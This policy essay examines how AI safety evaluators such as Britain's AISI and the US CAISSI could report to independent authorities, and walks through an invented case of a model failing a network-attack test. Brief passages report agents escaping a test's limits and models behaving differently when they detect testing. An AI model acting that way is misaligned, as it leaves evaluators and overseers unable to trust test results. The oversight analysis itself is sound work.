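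The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has shown what an independent authority can do. In January 2014, after Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, the board concluded by three votes to two that the programme had no sound legal basis. It also found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the programme in 2015.

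The board needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025 Trump dismissed its three Democrats, including Edward Felten, a computer scientist. Another seat was already empty, so only one member, a Republican, was left.

Felten and Travis LeBlanc sued. The board's governing law doesn't say that the president needs a reason to dismiss a member, but in May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled that Congress had meant to protect members, because the board couldn't oversee a government that could sack them at will. An appeals court suspended his order on 1 July, and the case came before a panel of that court in November 2026. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*, reports the argument of Felten and LeBlanc's lawyer that Congress showed its intent by moving the board out of the president's executive office and, in 2007, deleting the clause that said members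 served "at the pleasure of the President".

James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, points out that the case could affect other agencies. The case matters a lot for an AI commission, which would have to rely on the exception that *Trump v. Slaughter* left for bodies that only investigate and report to help Congress. The privacy board has a better claim to that exception than the FTC had, because it writes no binding rules and fines nobody, but it also advises the president, which weakens that claim. A commission that received CAISSI's findings would probably have the same strengths and weaknesses in court.

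Presidents can also disable a commission without dismissing anyone, by leaving its seats empty. The privacy board had no members for about five years after Congress rebuilt it in 2007, and it lacked a quorum from early 2017 until October 2018. Vacancies on a commission are usually related, because one president nominates all the members and can try to dismiss them all. *What is the Election Assistance Commission With No Commissioners?* (Blacksberg, 2026) reports that Trump removed every member of that bipartisan commission. If vacancies were unrelated and each of five seats were empty a fifth of the time, three or more would be empty together only about 6% of the time.

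A commission's staff may keep working without it. In April 2026 the privacy board's staff published a report on Section 702, the law that lets American agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants. Congress was due to vote that month on renewing the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a blog post that favours renewal, describes the report as a strong case for it. The report found that FBI searches for information about Americans fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025. Two of the concerns the post picks out were that agencies might be using their powers too little.

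In 2023 the board's Democratic majority wanted to require court approval for many of those searches, while its two Republicans disagreed. We can't know what the dismissed members would have concluded from the newer figures. But Congress got a report in the board's name with no dissent from them, which may be worse than no report, because readers could easily assume that the usual mix of members had endorsed it.

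Delegating powers to staff can partly protect an authority against losing its quorum, as the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions, shows. The board had no quorum for almost a year after Trump dismissed a member in January 2025, according to the National Law Review's *NLRB Has a Quorum* (2026). Its regional offices kept investigating some complaints and running elections, but nobody could issue final decisions. In its first published decision after the quorum returned, the board held that regional directors could keep using their delegated powers if it lost its quorum again, according to Mondaq's *The NLRB In April 2026* (2026).

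A law on an AI commission could likewise let its permanent staff receive findings, read test logs and publish the evaluator's own summaries even when the commission lacks a quorum. Anything that required the commission's judgement would have to wait until it had one.

### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act set up a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, which evaluates AI models and enforces the Act's rules on them. The panel can send the office a *qualified alert* if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the Union. It can also send one if it thinks a model meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", which bring extra duties for the developer.

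Suppose a biologist on the panel finds that a new model gives accurate help with making a toxin. The panel would write an alert that named a contact at the developer, described the facts and gave its reasons. If the panel needed more information, it could ask the Commission to demand it from the developer. The AI Office could then tell the European AI Board, which represents the member states, and demand documents or test the model. It could appoint panel members to do the testing.

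Under the Act, the office *may* do these things after an alert, but it doesn't have to. The alert goes to the same office that would have to act on it, so the panel is more a source of warnings for the evaluator than a second recipient of its findings. If the office suppressed its own finding, the panel might never learn of it.

The Commission selects the panel's members for their expertise from an open call, which it launched in June 2025 for up to 60 places. Members must be independent of AI developers, declare their interests publicly and take no instructions from anyone. But they serve two-year terms that the Commission can renew, so a member who wants another term has the same reason to please the Commission as an OBR chair has to please the chancellor. A single four-year term would be better.

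There is no public sign that the panel has sent an alert. We can conclude little from this, because the Commission could enforce the rules on these models only from August 2026. Even later, the absence of any public sign would be weak evidence unless the Commission had to publish how many alerts it received and what it did about each one.

The panel's main advantage is that its 60 specialists can keep their other jobs, so it doesn't have to match AI developers' salaries. Some may work at universities that want research grants from AI companies, so their declarations of interest need checking.

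### What the Commons committee got from AISI

The Commons business committee asked in July to meet AISI, but almost two months passed without confirmation. Byrne wrote to AISI's director to complain, explaining that the meeting was central to an inquiry into AI and the future of work. He gave the director eight days to reply and copied in Narayan, the AI minister.

The Treasury Committee had more success with another security body, the National Cyber Security Centre. Its chair wrote to the centre about advanced AI models on 25 June (Treasury Committee, *Correspondence from the Chair to the National Cyber Security Centre*, 2026), and the centre replied on 16 July (Treasury Committee, *Correspondence from the National Cyber Security Centre to the Chair*, 2026). Answering a letter is easier than arranging a meeting, so this doesn't prove that AISI was being evasive, but Byrne's committee could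 do little except complain.

A Commons committee can order people to attend and bring papers, but it struggles to punish anyone who refuses. In 2019 the Commons found Dominic Cummings, who had run the campaign to leave the European Union, in contempt for refusing to appear before a committee. It formally admonished him, and less than four months later he became the prime minister's chief adviser.

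AISI did appear on 13 October. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic gave evidence at the same hearing, followed by four developers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists possible questions for the companies, including whether testing before release should be compulsory and whether they would accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents.

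A committee is well suited to questions like these. Byrne said afterwards that senior officials had admitted the government still hadn't decided how or when to act. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports, in Polish, that OpenAI's representative promised to treat a warning from AISI or the intelligence agencies as a top priority, and that Anthropic's said the company would withdraw a model if it had convincing evidence that the model was dangerous. Both pointed out that they don't always control models that others host. The promises aren't legally binding, but AISI can now quote them to the companies.

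The committee is much less suited to discovering what AISI has left out. Under government guidance, officials appear before committees on behalf of their minister, so AISI's evidence is in effect the minister's too. AISI is also part of the Cabinet Office, which a different committee normally examines, but Narayan holds posts in both departments, which gives Byrne's committee a way to question him.

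Several committees were asking about AI at the same time. Three days before Byrne's letter, the chair of the Commons science committee had written to Narayan, in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), about OpenAI's agents escaping the limits of a test. Each might reasonably have assumed that another committee would follow up the details, as in Gailmard's model.

Even the Liaison Committee depended on what the prime minister chose to share. Lynch and Corbett report in *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* that Burnham received AISI's letter on self-improving AI over the weekend before he read from it to the MPs. The MPs probably had to question him about it without having read it.

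The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has since promised to keep its inquiry open and return to unanswered questions. That should help, because witnesses can otherwise wait for a committee to lose interest. It would help more if AISI had a legal duty to answer the committee's questions within, say, ten working days and to appear before it every three months. The committee would also need a few security-cleared technical staff of its own to advise it on what to ask.

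### Who checks the authority

Developers can try to win over the authority too. Lord Booth-Smith, who spoke for Anthropic at the October hearing, was chief of staff to Rishi Sunak when Sunak was prime minister. Nobody has shown that this influenced any MP, but a company that can't hire the evaluator's staff may be able to hire someone who knows the people overseeing them. The authority's members and staff should follow the same rules on shares, gifts and future jobs as the evaluator's staff.

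Partisanship is harder to prevent. An opposition politician may want bad news about AI as much as the minister wants good news, especially before an election. A committee with a government majority may not want to investigate. Khanna also asked why the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall from the American centre, but minority members like him can't compel an answer. One possible remedy is an old American law that lets any seven members of one House committee, or any five of its Senate counterpart, request information from an agency without the majority's agreement. The courts haven't settled whether members can enforce it. An authority for AI could give a third of its members the right to demand a test record and to publish a dissent.

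The more people read a secret annex, the more likely it is to leak. If each reader has a 1% chance of leaking it, an annex that goes to 11 MPs and nine staff has an 18% chance of leaking, compared with 3% if only three people read it. But three readers are less likely than 20 to notice a mistake. The authority could let a few cleared specialists read everything and give the other members the conclusions. It should also log who opened each file, so that a minister can't blame it for a leak from the minister's own office.

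The greatest difficulty may be overseers' lack of skill. Rost argues that oversight depends on overseers being able to evaluate what they oversee, and that this is becoming less true of advanced AI. Some models behave differently when they detect a test, so even a complete set of logs showing good behaviour may not show how a model would behave outside the test. A judge or an MP could therefore have every document and still approve a worthless evaluation.

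The authority could pay a second laboratory to repeat some of the evaluator's tests. Suppose AISI runs 40 tests a year and an official hides the result of one. If the second laboratory repeats ten, chosen at random after AISI has finished, it has a 25% chance of repeating the test whose result she hid. If being caught would cost her $3 million in future earnings, and a repeat would expose her, her expected loss is $750,000, less than the $1 million that a developer could offer in the earlier example. But if the laboratory repeats half of the highest-stakes tests, her expected loss from hiding the result of one of those is $1.5 million.

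A repeated test can also fail by chance. If an attack works once in 200 attempts on average, a laboratory that makes 200 attempts has a 37% chance of never succeeding. The authority shouldn't accuse AISI of exaggerating because of such a failure. It should have the laboratory use AISI's exact prompts first, then make enough attempts of its own to distinguish bad luck from a real disagreement.

The second laboratory needs access to the model, which only the developer can give before release. It also needs to report to someone other than the first laboratory's boss. AISI and CAISSI could check each other's work, but the White House could stop CAISSI from publishing a disagreement. A university or private evaluator might be freer if it didn't depend on the same developer for money. The authority could begin with open-weight models, which any competent laboratory can test.

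Outside peer review covers what repeating tests misses, such as whether AISI is running the right ones. Rost gives the FDA a "strong" rating for its accountability on medical devices that use AI, partly because advisory committees debate the evidence. This is one analyst's rating, but the method would suit an evaluator. Every year three or four outside specialists could examine a sample of AISI's evaluations and publish their criticisms, leaving out any dangerous details. They should come from different fields, because a panel of only AI researchers may share the evaluator's blind spots.

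The reviewers should examine the authority's work too. They could check whether it read the logs it claimed to have read and whether its objections were technically sound. Audit offices already accept similar reviews. American standards require government auditors to have an outside review at least every three years, and the Government Accountability Office has invited teams from other countries' audit offices to review its work.

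## Proposals for AI evaluators and one design worked through

No government has yet set up an evaluator that must report both to its ministry and to an authority the ministry can't instruct. Politicians and researchers in Britain and the United States proposed many plans in 2026, but most concern who may stop a dangerous model and include much less about who must be told that it is dangerous.

### The statute that Britain promised

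PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* quotes an early pledge to put AISI on a statutory footing and make AI companies release their safety data. In January 2025 the government repeated the AISI pledge and said it would soon consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025).

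The promised statute was meant to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers, so it might not have let AISI demand a model from them. It could still have made AISI harder to move or close. When *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) warned Burnham about self-improving AI, AISI's website still placed the institute in the department he had abolished four months earlier. The page was probably out of date, but no statute specified where AISI belonged either.

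The bill has not appeared. In Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025), an MP warned that intense lobbying had killed a popular safety bill in California and that Britain would face the same problem. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no movement under Burnham by September 2026. That month Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which leaves a bill possible but does not commit the government to one.

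Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a private member's bill to ban superintelligent AI, with a second reading scheduled for 13 November. Such bills rarely become law without the government's support, which his didn't have.

On 30 November Burnham told MPs that he wanted independent experts to check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the companies (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). But 10 Downing Street only offered companies AISI's help with this. It also said AISI would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

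### Two committees and two kinds of regulator

The Commons business committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, the bill would let a new regulator, separate from AISI, pause risky training, delay or ban a release, suspend a service, and make developers get their safety claims independently verified. Developers of high-risk systems would have to give independent evaluators meaningful access, and a material change to a system would trigger a new assessment.

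This would give AISI access to the models that developers want to sell in Britain, but it would do less for AISI's independence. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including model access, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. None of them concerns the appointment of AISI's director, its budget or its right to publish. Parliament could therefore close all ten, and the director would still have no more job security than any other senior official.

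In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, proposed a single independent body. IT Pro reports that the body would be the central point of contact for concerns about AI and could write codes of practice, set transparency requirements and impose sanctions. LBC's *UK 'ill-euipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI, committee warns* quotes Sobel as wanting it to "set policy, monitor performance" and enforce the rules.

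A statutory body outside the ministries would be harder for a minister to instruct than AISI is, but this one would combine jobs that the business committee wants to separate. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* reports that the committee also doesn't want the regulator to compromise AI's potential for economic growth. A developer's lawyers would cite that position whenever the regulator set a strict limit.

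An earlier proposal, the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, dealt more directly with AISI's place in government. It suggested making AISI an independent technical body, at arm's length from ministers and without regulatory powers. This would help guard against political capture, but AISI would still need developers' permission to test their models unless the law also gave it a right of access.

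British governments normally answer a select committee's report within two months. The business committee published its report on 18 November, so a reply is due by mid-January 2027.

### Congress after the midterms

On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously to advance a bill that would write CAISSI into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill, H.R. 9363, would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

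Congress decides each year how much of the authorised money to provide, so the centre could still get $10 million, or nothing. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to make it $100 million, but withdrew it. He also withdrew an amendment that would have removed a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

A law would make it harder for a commerce secretary to abolish CAISI. It wouldn't by itself give the centre a second authority to report to, or stop the president from removing its director.

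Obernolte has also drafted a wider bill, the Great American AI Act, with the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would make the same change to CAISI, add provisions on the safety of advanced models, and override many state AI laws. States such as California would lose some of their powers in exchange for a federal system whose main testing body has struggled to publish its results.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. The podcaster Rob Wiblin puts them at 250 or more of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. An AI bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, so with every Democrat in favor it would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so it would need about 40 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Trump is likely to veto any strict bill, since he wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and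 smart president, according to the Associated Press.

Wiblin suggests putting money for CAISSI into a bill that the president can't easily veto, such as the annual defence bill. The same bill could include a short clause requiring the centre to send its serious findings to Congress. The clause would cost almost nothing, though the president might fight it harder than the funding.

Democrats will also chair the committees from January, so they will be able to issue subpoenas, which Khanna couldn't do when he wrote to Lutnick in August. H.R. 9363 will lapse if it doesn't become law before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and someone would then have to reintroduce it.

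### An agency, a clearinghouse and a state

Rasser would use CAISSI as the technical core of a new federal agency. Its leaders would have fixed terms, its funding would be protected, and it would have to put its findings in writing. The agency would normally have 30 days to review a model before release. In an emergency, it could review a model in 72 hours and issue a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency had the finding independently validated and published a written decision within the next 30 days. A court could review the result.

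The best part of this plan is that a restriction ends if officials do nothing. The plan might not have shortened the June ban on Anthropic's models, which lasted 18 days, because it allows restrictions to last 30. But it would have required someone in government to test Amazon's claim before the ban began.

The fixed terms are more doubtful, because an agency that can order a company to restrict a model exercises executive power, and under *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can probably dismiss the people who run it.

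An agency's protected funding may not last if its head loses protection from dismissal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, gets its money from the Federal Reserve without a yearly vote in Congress, but its director has to request it. In February 2025 Russell Vought, whom Trump had made acting director, requested nothing for the next quarter.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) accepts that *Slaughter* has made federal agencies less independent and proposes relying on private auditors instead. A federal clearinghouse would accredit the auditors, collect fees from developers that opted in, and assign an auditor to each one. If it chose at random among eight auditors, each would have a one-in-eight chance of getting the same developer next time, whether it had been lenient or strict.

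Good evidence for this idea comes from pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors. A central pool paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less. The experiment made all these changes at once, so it can't show the effect of random assignment alone.

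Gujarat's factories couldn't refuse an audit, however. If the American scheme is voluntary, a developer that gets a strict auditor may leave. The president would also still have power over the clearinghouse, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

California has gone further than Congress in passing laws. Governor Gavin Newsom recently signed Senate Bill 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models' safety, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. On 18 November he published recommendations for making more use of these organisations. Random Lengths News reports that the state would set baseline standards and require independent tests both during training and before release. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to build its successors.

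This would separate the people who test models from the officials who set and enforce the limits. But these are only recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. A federal law like the one Obernolte and Trahan have drafted might override whatever his successor does with them.

### A dangerous result a week before release

The model and numbers in this example are invented. Suppose Parliament has passed a law that creates the regulator the Commons business committee wants and requires AISI to report to both a minister and an independent authority. AISI stays in the Cabinet Office, under the minister responsible for AI there. The independent authority is a commission of nine MPs and peers with a permanent technical staff. The law contains these rules.

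| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Test register | AISI records each test when it begins, and the authority can read the record |
| Same-day notice | Any result on an agreed list of dangers goes to the ministry, the authority and the regulator on the day it appears |
| Guaranteed access | The developer supplies the model until the regulator has decided, and can't sell an untested model |
| Limited comment | The developer can correct facts, and the minister can remove secret details if he signs for it |
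| Fixed publication | AISI publishes a summary on the day of release, or 30 days after the test if that is earlier |
| Standing staff | The authority's staff can receive findings, check logs and publish AISI's summary without the members |
| Joint dismissal | The minister can dismiss AISI's director only with the authority's consent |

Ministers have also set a limit in advance. A model can go on sale only if, with its safeguards on, it completes AISI's 32-step attack on a corporate network in fewer than 5% of attempts. That limit may be too generous. An attacker who tried 50 times against a 5% success rate would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, if nobody noticed the failures. Ministers should choose the limit, but AISI should tell them this first.

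A developer plans to release a model in seven days. On day 0, the model completes the attack in three of 20 attempts. That is 15%, but with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. AISI still sends the notice, because the result is on the list, and states this uncertainty. It also gives the developer what they need to find the fault.

By day 2 AISI has made another 100 attempts, and 14 of them have worked. The plausible range for the success rate is now 8% to 22%, all of it above the limit. The authority gets the test logs as well as the finding because the test is over.

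The developer adds a filter. By day 7, only two of 100 new attempts have worked. This looks like a pass, but the true rate could still be as high as 7%, so the regulator postpones the release for up to 14 days while AISI makes more attempts.

| Day | Who learns what | Who may object | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The ministry, the authority and the regulator get the same one-page notice | Nobody can stop it | Nothing |
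| 2 | All three get the full finding and a secret annex, and the developer gets a draft of the summary | The developer has until day 7 to correct facts, and so does the minister to remove secret details | Nothing |
| 7 | The regulator hears from AISI and the developer, then decides | The developer can go to court | A notice that the release is postponed because of a hacking risk |
| 30 | The ministry explains what it did, and the authority explains whether AISI's summary matches the logs | Each can publish its disagreement with the other | Both statements, and the number of redactions |

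By day 13 AISI has tested the filter 400 times, and eight attempts have got past it. The true rate is now probably between 1% and 4%, so the regulator lets the developer release the model on day 14. AISI publishes its summary that day, including the original result of 14 in 100.

AISI takes the measurements, ministers set the limit and the regulator applies it. The authority has no vote on the release, so when it later checks how the others behaved, nobody can accuse it of having approved the model. Without the regulator, the developer would decide alone whether to release the model, as it does in Britain now. AISI's summary would then come out on day 7, when the model went on sale with or without a new filter.

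### When the ministry delays

Suppose the government plans to announce on day 6 that the developer is making a large investment. The minister asks AISI's director to hold the notice until a second team has checked the result.

If she refuses, the same-day notice contains the problem. The minister can ignore his copy, but the authority and the regulator have identical copies with the same date. The joint dismissal rule also prevents him from dismissing her for sending it.

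If she agrees, the law works less well. The test register shows a test that began and hasn't finished, but that wouldn't look odd for a week or two, and by then the model is on sale. Parliament could close this gap by having the testing system send the notice automatically when a model completes the last step. That works for a test with a clear result, but not for a judgement, such as whether a model is too good at persuading people, because somebody has to make the judgement before there is anything to send.

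The minister could also claim that the sentence about hacking is secret and sign for its removal. The authority could then say publicly that it objects, without saying what he removed. Readers would learn that something was wrong, but they might not learn that they should update their software.

This design doesn't force the minister to act. If he doesn't warn the hospitals, the authority can only publish that fact on day 30. The regulator's postponement protects the hospitals in the meantime, as long as the model isn't available elsewhere. The design also doesn't stop the minister from steering AISI away from the model before a test begins, though giving the authority a right to request some tests would make that harder.

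### When the developer ends access

Suppose the developer cuts AISI off on day 1, after 20 attempts. Nothing in today's voluntary arrangements would limit the damage. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI relies on developers' goodwill and that its way of working is already under threat. AISI could report three successes in 20 attempts and say who stopped the test, but the developer would reply, correctly, that such a small sample proves little.

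Once the model was on sale, AISI could continue this test as a customer, since the test is done with the safeguards on. But it couldn't test the model with the safeguards off, and the public would be using a model with the fault.

In the hypothetical case, guaranteed access limits the failure because the developer can't sell the model in Britain until AISI has finished evaluating it. The company loses sales every day that it refuses access. The rule doesn't help if the developer releases the model only abroad or uses it only internally, or if the White House has told the developer not to cooperate.

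A developer can also try to shape the report after the test is finished. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Some of those redactions may have protected real trade secrets. The rule on limited comment protects AISI from this kind of pressure, because AISI decides whether to accept a correction. A private evaluator whose contract lets the company approve its report lacks that protection.

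### When the authority leaks

On day 3, someone on the authority's staff tells a newspaper that the model can break into corporate networks. If only the notice leaks, the damage is modest. The developer is embarrassed, some of its investors sell their shares, and its engineers may be less frank with AISI next time. Attackers learn that an attack exists but not how it works.

If the secret annex leaks, anyone who reads it also learns how the attack works, and no rule can make the instructions secret again. The regulator can limit the harm by keeping the model off the market until the developer has blocked the attack, but it could do nothing if the model's weights were already public. Restricting the annex to a few cleared specialists and logging who opens it would only make a leak less likely.

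A safety body should keep sending findings to an authority that leaks. Otherwise, a minister who wanted to be rid of the second reporting line could leak something himself and blame the authority. It is safer to suspend the people whose names are in the log and have an outsider investigate while the notices continue than to cut the authority off.

### When the authority has no quorum

If Parliament dissolved for an election five days before the test, the authority would have no members. It would stay that way for months if the new government were slow to nominate them.

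The rule on standing staff prevents most of the damage this failure could cause, because officials receive the notice on day 0, read the logs after day 2 and can publish AISI's summary if AISI doesn't.

Whether to object publicly to a redaction is a political judgement, so the staff can't make it. The minister therefore has more room to hide things during an election, when he may also have more reason to. The law could make any redaction made during that period expire 30 days after the new members take their seats, unless the minister justifies it to them.

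The absence of members must not count as the authority's consent. The law should require the authority's agreement before the minister can dismiss the director, so that he has to wait if it has no members. If the law let him dismiss her unless the authority objected, he could wait until an election left it without members and dismiss her then.

### The same case in Washington

In the United States, a president could cause several of these failures at once. He could dismiss CAISSI's director on day 1 and order the commerce secretary to say nothing. If the authority were a commission, he could also try to remove enough of its members to leave it without a quorum. A court would probably strike down the rule on joint dismissal if it let the commission block the president.

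Congress's audit office would be a safer recipient than a commission, because the president can't dismiss its head. An automatic notice would also help, because it would reach the auditors on day 0, before the president had dismissed anybody. The notice would be easier to defend in court if it disclosed only that a serious result exists and when CAISSI found it. Congressional committees could then subpoena the rest.
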